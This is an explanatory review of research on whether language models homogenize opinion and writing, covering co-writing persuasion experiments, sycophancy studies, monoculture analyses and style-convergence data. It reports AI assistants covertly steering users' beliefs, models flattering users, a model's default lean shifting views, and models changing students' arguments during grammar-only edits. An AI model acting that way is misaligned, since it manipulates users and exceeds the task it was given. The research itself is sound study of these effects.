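# Will AI homogenize opinion? The evidence that language models shift users' views

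## What would it take for AI to homogenize opinion?

Opinion homogenization means that views across a population become less varied. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, could plausibly cause it because so many people now consult the same few models. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later, Alphabet announced that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

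We can't tell much about whether AI will homogenize opinion from the number of people who use it alone. A newspaper prints one text for all its readers, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and the answer depends on what that user has typed. Whether a billion people are hearing the same views therefore depends on how the models work.

### Why many users may get similar answers

A language model generates text by computing a probability for each possible next word, given the words so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick is partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random, so two people who ask the same question seldom get the same sentences. But their answers are drawn from the same probabilities, and where those heavily favour one idea, most users will get that idea in varying words.

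In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests of the kind real users make, such as a motto for a social media page. They collected 50 answers per request from each model and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with a maximum score of 1. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so switching to another company's chatbot may not give a user much variety.

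How surprising those numbers are depends on what one compares them with. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 604 of the 750 answers compared time to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested. They also found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity, because both answers responded to the same request. The original study's pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so it is unclear how much more alike the models' answers are than people's would be. Schaeffer and colleagues could also make the answers more varied just by changing the prompt.

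Researchers use the term monoculture for the wider condition in which many people rely on the same model, or on models that behave alike, and so share the same errors and omissions. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. In hiring, every firm that uses the same model can reject the same applicant because the model misjudged them.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for monoculture in forecasting. Three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar tuning on human feedback and a common architecture as possible causes. But shared outcomes can also produce a high correlation. An error here is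 the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any insight or prejudice. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that a finding of monoculture depends on what the researcher assumes independence would look like, and on which models and questions are compared.

### The steps from model to population

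Even a perfect monoculture of models would not by itself make people think alike. For that, four things have to happen:

1. The models' answers lean the same way on a question.
2. Users take up what the models produce.
3. Users' beliefs change, and not only their words.
4. The new beliefs lie closer together than the old ones did.

The most important lean here is a model's default one, the direction its answers tilt when nobody has told it to take a side. A model can lean this way without openly arguing for a view. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) call influence "latent persuasion" when it arises because a model produces some views more often than others. For example, a writing assistant that keeps completing sentences in favour of social media makes that view the easiest one to express.

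People can express a view without holding it. A person may accept a suggested sentence to save typing without changing their mind, which is why Jakesch and colleagues measured what participants wrote separately from what they believed afterwards. Texts can also become more alike where no belief is at stake, as the short stories did in Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser's experiment. But researchers can also underestimate influence. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term Measurements* that it can build up over many sessions in amounts too small for a single-session test to detect. They make a case for longer studies but do not measure the size of the accumulated effect.

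Spiro's study found that models had no statistically significant influence on human forecasts once the analysis accounted for the fact that forecasters and models both move towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and the forecasters were unusually skilled, so this is weak evidence about ordinary users.

### Opinion shift and spread

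Homogenization is a reduction in the spread of opinion, which is how far apart people's views lie. It is easy to confuse with an opinion shift, which is a change in a person's view or a group's average view. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance between each person's view and the group's average.

If five people place themselves at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on a scale from 0 (strongly against a policy) to 10 (strongly in favour), their average is 5 and their standard deviation is 2.83. Suppose a model then moves each of them 10% of the way towards 6. Someone at x moves to x' = 0.9x + 0.1(6), so the person at 1 moves to 1.5 and the person at 9 moves to 8.7. The table compares this with other effects a model might have.

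| Effect of the model | New positions | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5.0 | 2.83 |
| Pulls everyone 10% of the way towards 6 | 1.5, 3.3, 5.1, 6.9, 8.7 | 5.1 | 2.55 |
| Moves everyone up by 0.1 | 1.1, 3.1, 5.1, 7.1, 9.1 | 5.1 | 2.83 |
| Pulls everyone 10% of the way towards 5 | 1.4, 3.2, 5.0, 6.8, 8.6 | 5.0 | 2.55 |
| Agrees with everyone, moving them 10% further from 5 | 0.6, 2.8, 5.0, 7.2, 9.4 | 5.0 | 3.11 |

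A change in the average, however large or well measured, cannot show that opinion has homogenized. An average of 5.1 is possible with or without homogenization. An unchanged average doesn't rule out homogenization either, because a model that pulls everyone towards the existing middle reduces the spread of opinion without moving the average.

Who uses the model also matters, because a model with one fixed lean can drive people further apart if only some of them use it. Suppose the model leans to 10, and only the people at 7 and 9 consult it. Each moves 10% of the way toward 10, to 7.3 and 9.1, and the standard deviation of the whole group rises to 2.90.

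Experiments on persuasion mostly report effect sizes based on averages. The common measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* warns that these values are arbitrary. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* cites lower benchmarks of 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65 for social psychology. In the five-person example, the pull towards 6 reduces the spread by a tenth, but its d is about 0.04, which most experiments would miss. Moving all five people up by one point would give a d of 0.35 without changing the spread.

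The model in the table that agrees with everyone is an extreme case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) provides some evidence that sycophancy can do harm. In a task where people had to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers, an ordinary chatbot did as much harm as one instructed to confirm the user's guess. Both made people less likely to find the rule and more confident in their answers.

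But an agreeable chatbot can still bring people with opposing views closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants decisions from a set of 30 tasks, including stock forecasts, gifts to another person and support for public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, and in some rounds they then talked to a chatbot. It offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations narrower than without a chat. A more sycophantic version reduced this narrowing but did not widen the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that the chatbot also raised points people had overlooked, and that this information outweighed the flattery. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected the opposite result. Their measure compares the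 averages of the two camps, so it would not detect people within a camp moving closer together or further apart.

### Averaging models and the feedback loop

The five people above used the model once. If the pull towards 6 repeats, their average rises to 5.65 after ten rounds and their standard deviation falls to 0.99. Eventually everyone reaches 6. This outcome assumes that people feel no attachment to their starting positions and that the model never changes.

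Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, relax both. They build on a long line of averaging models, in which people repeatedly replace their position with a weighted average of their own and others'. Their subject is writing style, which they represent as a set of probabilities over features such as word choices and sentence constructions. In each round an author's style changes as follows:

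new style = (1 − α) × old style + α × [(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style]

The number α is how fast the author adapts. The number λ, which Thejaswi and colleagues call conformity, is how much weight the author gives to the model's style over a fixed personal preference. They then vary the model, which may be a shared model that never changes, a shared model that developers keep updating on what the authors write, or a personalized model for each author that learns partly from that author and partly from everyone.

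With a fixed shared model and full conformity (λ = 1), differences between authors' styles shrink exponentially toward zero. With less conformity, each author settles on a compromise between the model's style and the one they prefer. If λ is the same for everyone, the gap between any two authors' styles shrinks to 1 − λ times the gap between their preferred styles.

Letting the shared model learn from its users creates a feedback loop in which the authors write more like the model and their text then shapes its next version. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that this loop reinforces homogenization, but in the equations of Thejaswi and colleagues it doesn't always do so. If all authors conform equally, the model drifts to a weighted average of their preferred styles and its original style stops mattering, but the gaps between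 authors end up exactly as large as with a fixed model. If some authors conform more than others, the loop can also change the gaps, and in Thejaswi and colleagues' baseline simulation the learning model left less diversity than the fixed one. The equations also assume that the model copies its users' average accurately, whereas the argument for reinforcement depends on the idea that next-word prediction favours the common over the rare.

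Personalization widens the gaps. If a share ρ of what each model learns comes from its own user, the fraction of the gap that survives is (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ). At λ = 0.5, half the gap survives with no personalization, three quarters when ρ is two thirds, and all of it when each model learns only from its own user. In simulations with 100 authors, final diversity rose from 0.057 to 0.171 as ρ went from 0 to 1. The fraction cannot exceed 1, so these equations cannot represent a sycophantic model that drives people further apart than they would otherwise be.

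Thejaswi and colleagues also ask why authors would conform. A standard style is easier to read and may please reviewers, but each author who adopts it makes everyone else a little less distinctive and has no reason to take that into account. This does no harm if nobody values distinctiveness. But suppose each author gives a weight of 2 to matching the model's style, 1 to keeping their own style, and 1 to standing apart from others. By the paper's formula, everyone moves halfway to the model's style, although total welfare would be highest if nobody moved. Diversity falls to a quarter of the level that is best for the group. They call the ratio of the best level to the actual one the price of monoculture, which here is 4.

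All of this concerns language, not belief, as Thejaswi and colleagues stress, and people who write alike can still disagree. The writers in their analysis are also influenced only by the language model, and the simulations use invented parameters. Applying the arithmetic to opinion means assuming that people adjust their beliefs the way these writers adjust their style. On that assumption, with λ = 0.5 and a fixed model at 6, the five people would end at 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5, with half their original spread. If the model learned equally from all five, they would end at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Their spread would again be halved, but their average would end at its original value of 5.

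*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models how beliefs change when people listen to both one another and an AI system. Each person starts with one imperfect piece of evidence about an unknown quantity, then repeatedly averages the AI's output with the beliefs of the people they listen to. The AI in turn learns from everyone's current beliefs. All beliefs converge on a single value, but they would do so without the AI too, because people in this kind of model always reach consensus if they all influence one another, directly or through others. The AI changes how far that consensus lies from the best estimate that all the evidence would support. If the AI updates too quickly, it mostly feeds people's existing distortions back to them, and no way of weighting its training data reliably improves accuracy across different social networks. Using separate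 systems for separate communities or topics does reliably improve accuracy. Since consensus would form anyway, these results concern the accuracy of a shared belief and cannot show that AI caused people to share it.

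## Does using a language model change what people think?

The averaging calculation depends on people's beliefs moving towards what a language model produces. Experiments since 2023 have found that they do move this way, at least briefly and modestly.

In the experiment that began this line of research, Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote unaided. The others had a writing assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. When a writer paused, the assistant suggested how to continue. The writer could accept the suggestion word by word with the tab key, ask for another or keep typing.

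Before each request to GPT-3, the software added a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society (for 508 participants) or bad for it (for 491). When a writer argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3 tended to drift back towards the writer's opinion, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Raters checked a sample of the complete sentences that the assistant suggested and found that 86% supported the intended side.

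A separate group of 500 people then judged the participants' posts sentence by sentence. The assistant about doubled the odds that a sentence argued its side (2.04 times the odds when the assistant praised social media, and 2.0 times when it criticized social media).

Participants' haste may explain part of the assistant's effect on their posts, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. They wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and about 25% jointly with the assistant, and took only 11.5% whole from it. The effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but people who spent four to six minutes still wrote posts that leaned the assistant's way (d = 0.34, against 0.5 for all participants).

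Participants' beliefs also shifted. In a survey after the writing task, 35% of the control group said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had praised it (d = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted answers by a similar amount in the other direction (d = 0.19). The effect on beliefs was less than half as large as the effect on the text.

Only 10% of participants who already shared the assistant's opinion, and 30% of those who didn't, recognized that its suggestions were unbalanced. About a third of the first group and a fifth of the second thought the assistant had affected their argument.

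### Why writing with an assistant might change a belief

Jakesch and colleagues consider three explanations. The simplest is that the suggestions gave writers new information or arguments. They doubt that this explains the whole effect, because new arguments should persuade people gradually, whereas the posts favored the assistant's position from the first sentence. That reasoning is suggestive at best, because people can accept a suggested sentence before they believe it, so the slant of the text may not show when their beliefs changed.

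Social pressure is another possibility. People sometimes treat computers like other people, and participants may have gone along with the assistant as they would with a knowledgeable colleague. Most participants credited it with expertise. Even among those it contradicted, only 15% said it lacked knowledge. But nothing in their comments suggested that they felt obliged to comply.

The remaining explanation is that the assistant changed people's behaviour, and their beliefs followed. According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people without a firm opinion work out what they think partly by observing their own behaviour. Someone who has just written four sentences praising social media may conclude that they like it. Jakesch and colleagues point out that the influence was strong among people who accepted many suggestions. But people who already agreed with the assistant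 also accepted more suggestions, so this pattern isn't conclusive.

Three members of the team later studied the writing process more closely in *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026). They interviewed 19 people who had just written with a similar assistant, playing back a recording of each session as they talked. Many said that a suggestion would appear before they had finished a thought, and they would begin asking whether they agreed with it instead of what they believed. They often accepted a point they would not have raised, then supported it with an example from their own life. They felt in control because they could always delete the text. Even writers who rejected the suggestions could end up arguing against them, so the suggestions still determined the subject.

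The team also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the original experiment. If participants saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness or online bullying, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were 3.97 times as high. Counting only text the participants typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. These figures probably exaggerate the assistant's influence, because it continued the writer's text and would sometimes have picked up a topic the writer had already begun. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is firmer evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than the control group, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

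Bhat and colleagues suggest this could help explain the change in belief, because people tend to be more convinced by arguments they have elaborated on themselves. They did not test that link directly.

### More topics, and a baseline

The 2023 experiment had several weaknesses. The bias was deliberate and much stronger than most people would meet in an ordinary product. The researchers tested a single topic, which they chose partly because few people hold entrenched views on it. They also didn't ask for participants' opinions beforehand, in case people felt committed to their first answer. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups sound without that baseline, but it can't show how far any one person's opinion moved.

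The researchers instead asked participants after the task what they had believed before it. The assistant also skewed these answers, by 0.14 standard deviations. Every comparison between participants who agreed with the assistant and those who disagreed, including the figures on who noticed its slant, relies on these skewed answers.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed some of these problems in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). Their two experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 2026).

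In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. On a five-point scale, those who received suggestions in favour of testing from GPT-3.5 ended up nearly half a point closer to that view than people who wrote unaided. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. They were not a random subset, but that probably doesn't explain the result. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none would, if anything, have started further from its position.

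Another group in this experiment read the AI's arguments as a list before writing without help. Their views shifted less than those of people who saw the arguments as suggestions while writing, so information alone doesn't seem to explain the full effect. But people may pay closer attention to a suggestion in the middle of their own sentence than to a list.

Interaction also appears to matter in chat. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments with British adults that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The advantage was 52% for GPT-4.5.

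In the second Williams-Ceci experiment, researchers added the missing baseline by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. They then assigned each person to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Participants who received these suggestions moved from their earlier answers towards the assistant's side, while the control group did not. The effect therefore extends beyond mild topics like social media.

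The team told some participants before the task that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither group shifted any less, though the team had expected the warnings to help. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University who worked on both studies, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

Warnings can work in other settings. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 people, a language model argued against a misconception that participants held. The model was 23% to 28% less persuasive when participants were told beforehand that it was biased against their own party. A message about bias that named no side had significantly less effect. People may need to know which way a model leans, and to see that lean as hostile, before they discount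 what it produces. The format could also explain the difference, because a person debating a chatbot knows that its messages are meant to persuade them.

### Models that nobody biased

In all the co-writing experiments, researchers chose the model's bias. Most people use models that nobody has told to take a side, so the influence of a model's default lean is more relevant to everyday use. There is less evidence on this, and the effects are smaller.

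In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some participants read Wikipedia summaries, while others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to write as a historian and teacher, with no political instruction. Everyone then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

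Participants who read Wikipedia averaged 3.47, and those who read GPT-4o's summaries averaged 3.57 (d = 0.14). Those who read summaries deliberately given a liberal framing averaged 3.67 (d = 0.28). All the summaries were factually accurate, so any influence came from emphasis and wording.

The effect of the default summaries is fragile. It was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives when Shu and colleagues analyzed each group separately. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate support for no effect within each group. The comparison also shows only that people who read GPT-4o's summaries ended up to the left of people who read Wikipedia, which isn't a neutral baseline.

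Both events were campaigns by the left, so a sympathetic account of the participants might look liberal for that reason alone. But Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also tended towards a liberal framing when it summarized other kinds of events, including anti-union protests. They did not test whether those summaries changed anyone's opinion.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) found a default effect in an experiment with spoken conversations. British participants talked with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes. Before and after, they rated their views on a scale from 0 (feminism has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). The 616 participants included a control group who recorded their views without talking to a model.

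When the model had no assigned position, it moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", relative to the control group. It moved them 0.96 points in that direction when the researchers told it to hold that view, but only 0.38 points the other way when told to hold the opposite view. The researchers never told it to persuade anyone.

The model also argued less well against what appeared to be its default view. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it engaged with the reasons of 24.5% of the users who disagreed, compared with 82.7% when it argued the opposite. It flattered users in nearly every conversation, but flattery was not associated with how much they changed their minds.

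This evidence covers one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. Good arguments that feminism has gone too far may be scarcer or less socially acceptable, whatever the model's lean. Some participants may also have shifted their answers towards what they thought was respectable.

### How long the shifts last

A small shift that disappears within a day would matter little, unless daily use of models kept renewing it. Neither co-writing study followed participants over time, nor did Frantzi and colleagues. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift they caused was probably temporary. The best evidence on duration comes from studies of chatbots that researchers had told to persuade people.

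In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on political opinions remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that much less remained in a longer follow-up. It covered 2,782 people, five to ten months after they had discussed a British policy issue with either an AI system or a human persuader. On a 100-point scale, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of its original size. The effect of the human persuaders, some of them champion debaters, had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

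*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an effect on moral judgments that had not faded after two weeks. But fewer than 50 people took part in the follow-up, and the result barely reached statistical significance after the researchers excluded two outliers.

If the co-writing effect faded as the chatbots' effect did, it would shrink from d = 0.22 to about 0.03 within ten months. Nobody has checked whether it does. Beliefs that people put into their own words might last longer than beliefs they took from a chatbot, and a person who writes with the same assistant every day is influenced again each time. But repeated exposure might have less and less effect, and none of these experiments can show which happens.

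### What this means for the spread of opinion

Naaman told Science News (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*) that AI can have the effect of "homogenizing our words and creativity, but also our thoughts". His experiments show that a writing assistant can influence what people think, but because they compare only average opinions, they don't show that opinions become more alike.

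In the 2023 experiment, the two assistants moved people's opinions apart. Participants were assigned at random, so the two groups should have started with similar opinions. Afterwards, the group that used the favourable assistant and the group that used the critical one were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If half a population used each assistant, and opinions within each half stayed as varied as before, the spread of opinion across the whole population would rise by about 2%.

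The history summaries show that the effect on the gap between political groups can depend on whose views shift. Summaries with a deliberate liberal framing moved liberals, moderates and conservatives to the left by nearly the same amount (0.21, 0.18 and 0.19 points), which changes the average but barely changes the distance between the groups. Summaries with a conservative framing had a significant effect only on conservatives, whom they moved 0.17 points further to the right. Such a summary would widen the gap between the two sides even if everyone read the same one.

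The voice experiment comes closest to showing that opinions narrow. The model with no assigned position had more effect on people who started further from its apparent lean. According to the study's regression, two people who began 5 points apart would end about 5.1 points apart on average in the control group, and about 4.5 points apart after talking to the model. Homogenization would produce this pattern, but the regression describes only the average movement from each starting point. People who began with the same opinion may have left their separate conversations with different ones, which would add to the spread.

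## Does AI make people's writing and ideas more alike?

Experiments on attitudes mostly compare averages, but researchers who study writing often measure spread directly, by scoring how similar the texts in a group are. Most have found that texts written with AI help are more alike, though how much more depends on the kind of help. The evidence is stronger for style than for meaning.

### Short stories with AI ideas

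The best-known experiment is about fiction. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure on the open seas, in a jungle or on another planet. One randomly chosen group wrote unaided, a second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Nearly nine in ten of those who could request ideas asked for at least one.

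Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas. They rated each story's novelty and its usefulness, which meant how well it suited its audience and whether it could become a publishable book. Access to one AI idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4% and usefulness ratings by 3.7%. Access to five raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings by 9.0%.

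The least creative writers gained the most. Before the task, everyone took a short creativity test in which they listed ten words as different in meaning as possible. Among low scorers, access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%, which brought their stories level with those of high scorers. The high scorers' ratings barely changed.

To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser used embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b measures how closely their directions match:

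cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's vector with the average vector of the other stories in its group and multiplied the result by 100.

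Stories scored 0.87 points higher than unaided stories when writers had access to one AI idea, and 0.72 points higher when they had access to five. Both groups' stories were also about 4 points closer to the AI ideas, which suggests that the ideas anchored the writers.

Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. A writer whose AI-inspired story earns better ratings has a reason to use AI again, but if everyone does so, stories become less varied overall. Thejaswi and colleagues describe the same conflict mathematically with their "price of monoculture".

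Doshi and Hauser report the rises in similarity as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range among unaided stories, which was 8.10 points from the lowest score to the highest. Both rises were therefore less than one point. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) gives the unaided average as 89.96 out of 100, so similarity rose by less than 1%. Later papers have wrongly described the result as a 10.7% increase in similarity.

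But comparing the rise with the full scale understates the effect, because eight-sentence adventure stories on three set topics will all score high, whoever writes them. The standard errors imply that the scores of unaided stories had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the rise was roughly half a standard deviation, which is conventionally a medium effect.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), a meta-analysis that pools the results of several studies, found a larger effect. It estimated that people working with AI produced more creative work than people working alone (g = 0.27) but less diverse work (g = −0.863). Hedges' g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples, so the second figure means that diversity scores were 0.86 standard deviations lower, not that 86% of the diversity disappeared.

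That estimate rests on only six comparisons from four studies with 1,017 participants, and two of the six come from Doshi and Hauser's experiment. The results also varied widely, though much more in the size of the effect than in its direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.328 to −0.398, and the estimate shrinks to −0.656 without the most extreme comparison.

### Is the cause AI, or the same prompt for everyone?

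Doshi and Hauser's software sent GPT-4 the same request for every writer given the same topic. Wan and Kalman suspected that this explained the result. When they ran the "different planet" request 30 times, the resulting plots had an average similarity to one another of 90.99.

They then wrote prompts for ten invented personas, including a comedy-loving technophile from the Caribbean, and used GPT-4o to generate 30 plots for each. Plots from different personas had an average similarity of 82.93. In an experiment modelled on the original, people who could request plots from this pool wrote stories that were no more alike than stories written without AI help.

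With only 97 stories, the experiment had a 55% chance of detecting effects of the size it observed. Even so, its margins of error exclude increases in similarity as large as those Doshi and Hauser found. A bigger weakness is that no group received plots from the original uniform prompt, so the comparison is between two experiments that also used different models. The result still suggests that stories converge because writers start from similar ideas, and that AI help need not make stories more alike if the ideas vary.

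*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a task closer to opinion. Each of the 247 participants wrote a creative essay and an argumentative essay, the latter on a question such as what students should learn at school. Some worked alone, some received brief feedback from either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, and some had both assistants in different roles. For argumentative essays, one assistant raised counterarguments while the other focused on logic and evidence. The researchers used a language model to extract each essay's main points, then measured how similar those points were across writers.

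Using one assistant made the essays' points slightly more alike, but using two did not. Both improved the essays' quality. The difference between one assistant and two was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065), so the advantage of using two is tentative.

| Experiment | AI help | Similarity without AI | Similarity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser | One idea, uniform prompt | 89.96 | 90.83 |
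| Doshi and Hauser | Up to five ideas, uniform prompt | 89.96 | 90.68 |
| Wan and Kalman | One idea, varied personas | 90.59 | 90.10 |
| Wan and Kalman | Up to five ideas, varied personas | 90.59 | 90.23 |
| Kumar and colleagues | One assistant | 73.5 | 74.8 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Two assistants, different roles | 73.5 | 73.7 |

All scores in the table are out of 100. Scores in the last two rows are lower partly because Kumar and colleagues compared individual points with one another, while the other two teams compared whole stories with a group average.

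The two assistants came from different companies and had different roles, so the experiment can't separate the effects of company and role. The roles may have mattered more, because different companies' models often give similar answers to the same request. In the *Artificial Hivemind* study, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a short description of a range of slim iPhone cases. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "sleek, without compromising". Paraphrased requests could still produce the same phrases.

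This sameness is not total. Jiang and colleagues described the models' metaphors about time as two main clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined answers from 43 of the models in that study and found that 90.2% compared time to a river and only 3.3% to weaving. The rest made a variety of rarer comparisons. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that because these rarer ideas already appear under an ordinary prompt, a better prompt can draw out more of them.

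People can also supply the variety themselves. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested stories produced in a chain of planning, writing, reviewing and revising. All-AI chains produced more creative but less diverse stories than all-human chains. When a person did only the planning and AI did the rest, the stories were more diverse than all-AI ones and just as creative. Having a person do the revising also added diversity, but it made the stories less creative. Like the persona experiment, this suggests that the source of the initial idea matters a great deal.

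### Writing outside the laboratory

The largest study of real-world writing found that style had converged. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts. It measured how much the complexity of writing varied between texts each month in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. That variation declined in all three after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

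The timing alone doesn't prove that AI was responsible. Variation among the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT, although it fell faster afterward. For Reddit stories and abstracts, changes in the share of text that detection software flagged as AI-written helped to predict later changes in variation, but for local news they did not.

Sourati and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 2,000 Reddit stories and abstracts written before ChatGPT. They report that this reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50%, equivalent to a fall of 11% to 29% in the standard deviation. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, however, the variance rose, though not significantly.

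The texts largely kept their meaning. Across all the team's rewrites, 87% of the similarity scores with the originals were above 0.95. That threshold is less demanding than it sounds, because Wan and Kalman, using the same embedding model, found an average similarity of 0.83 between unaided stories by different people. A rewrite that scores 0.95 is much closer to its original than those stories were to each other, but it could still differ on an important point.

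Rewriting also removed clues about the author. Programs that the team had trained to infer personal traits from text became less accurate at predicting age, personality and party. They also labelled more authors as Democrats, including some who were Republicans. The authors had written the texts years earlier, so the new labels did not reflect a change in their politics.

### When an edit changes the argument

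*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found larger changes in meaning. The researchers used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021. Each student had revised their essay without AI after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then compared the models' revisions with the students'.

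The students' revisions were small and changed the essays in different ways. The models made larger changes that tended to move the essays in the same direction, even when the instruction was to correct only the grammar. One student had argued that America was not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion.

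Differences in method might explain why this study and Sourati and colleagues' disagree about meaning. They used different models and texts, and Abdulhai and colleagues also supplied expert comments that asked for substantive changes. The two findings can also be partly reconciled, because an edit that reverses one claim in an essay may leave its overall similarity score high if nearly all the rest is still about the same subject.

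Edited essays can all shift in the same direction and still differ from one another as much as before. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the edited essays in their study became less diverse, and they illustrate this with two-dimensional plots. Such plots discard much of the information in an embedding. In Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis of metaphors, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation.

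In a second part of the study, Abdulhai and colleagues looked more directly at the positions people express. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini however they liked. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher among people who relied on it heavily than in the group without AI. People who used it only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of the group without AI.

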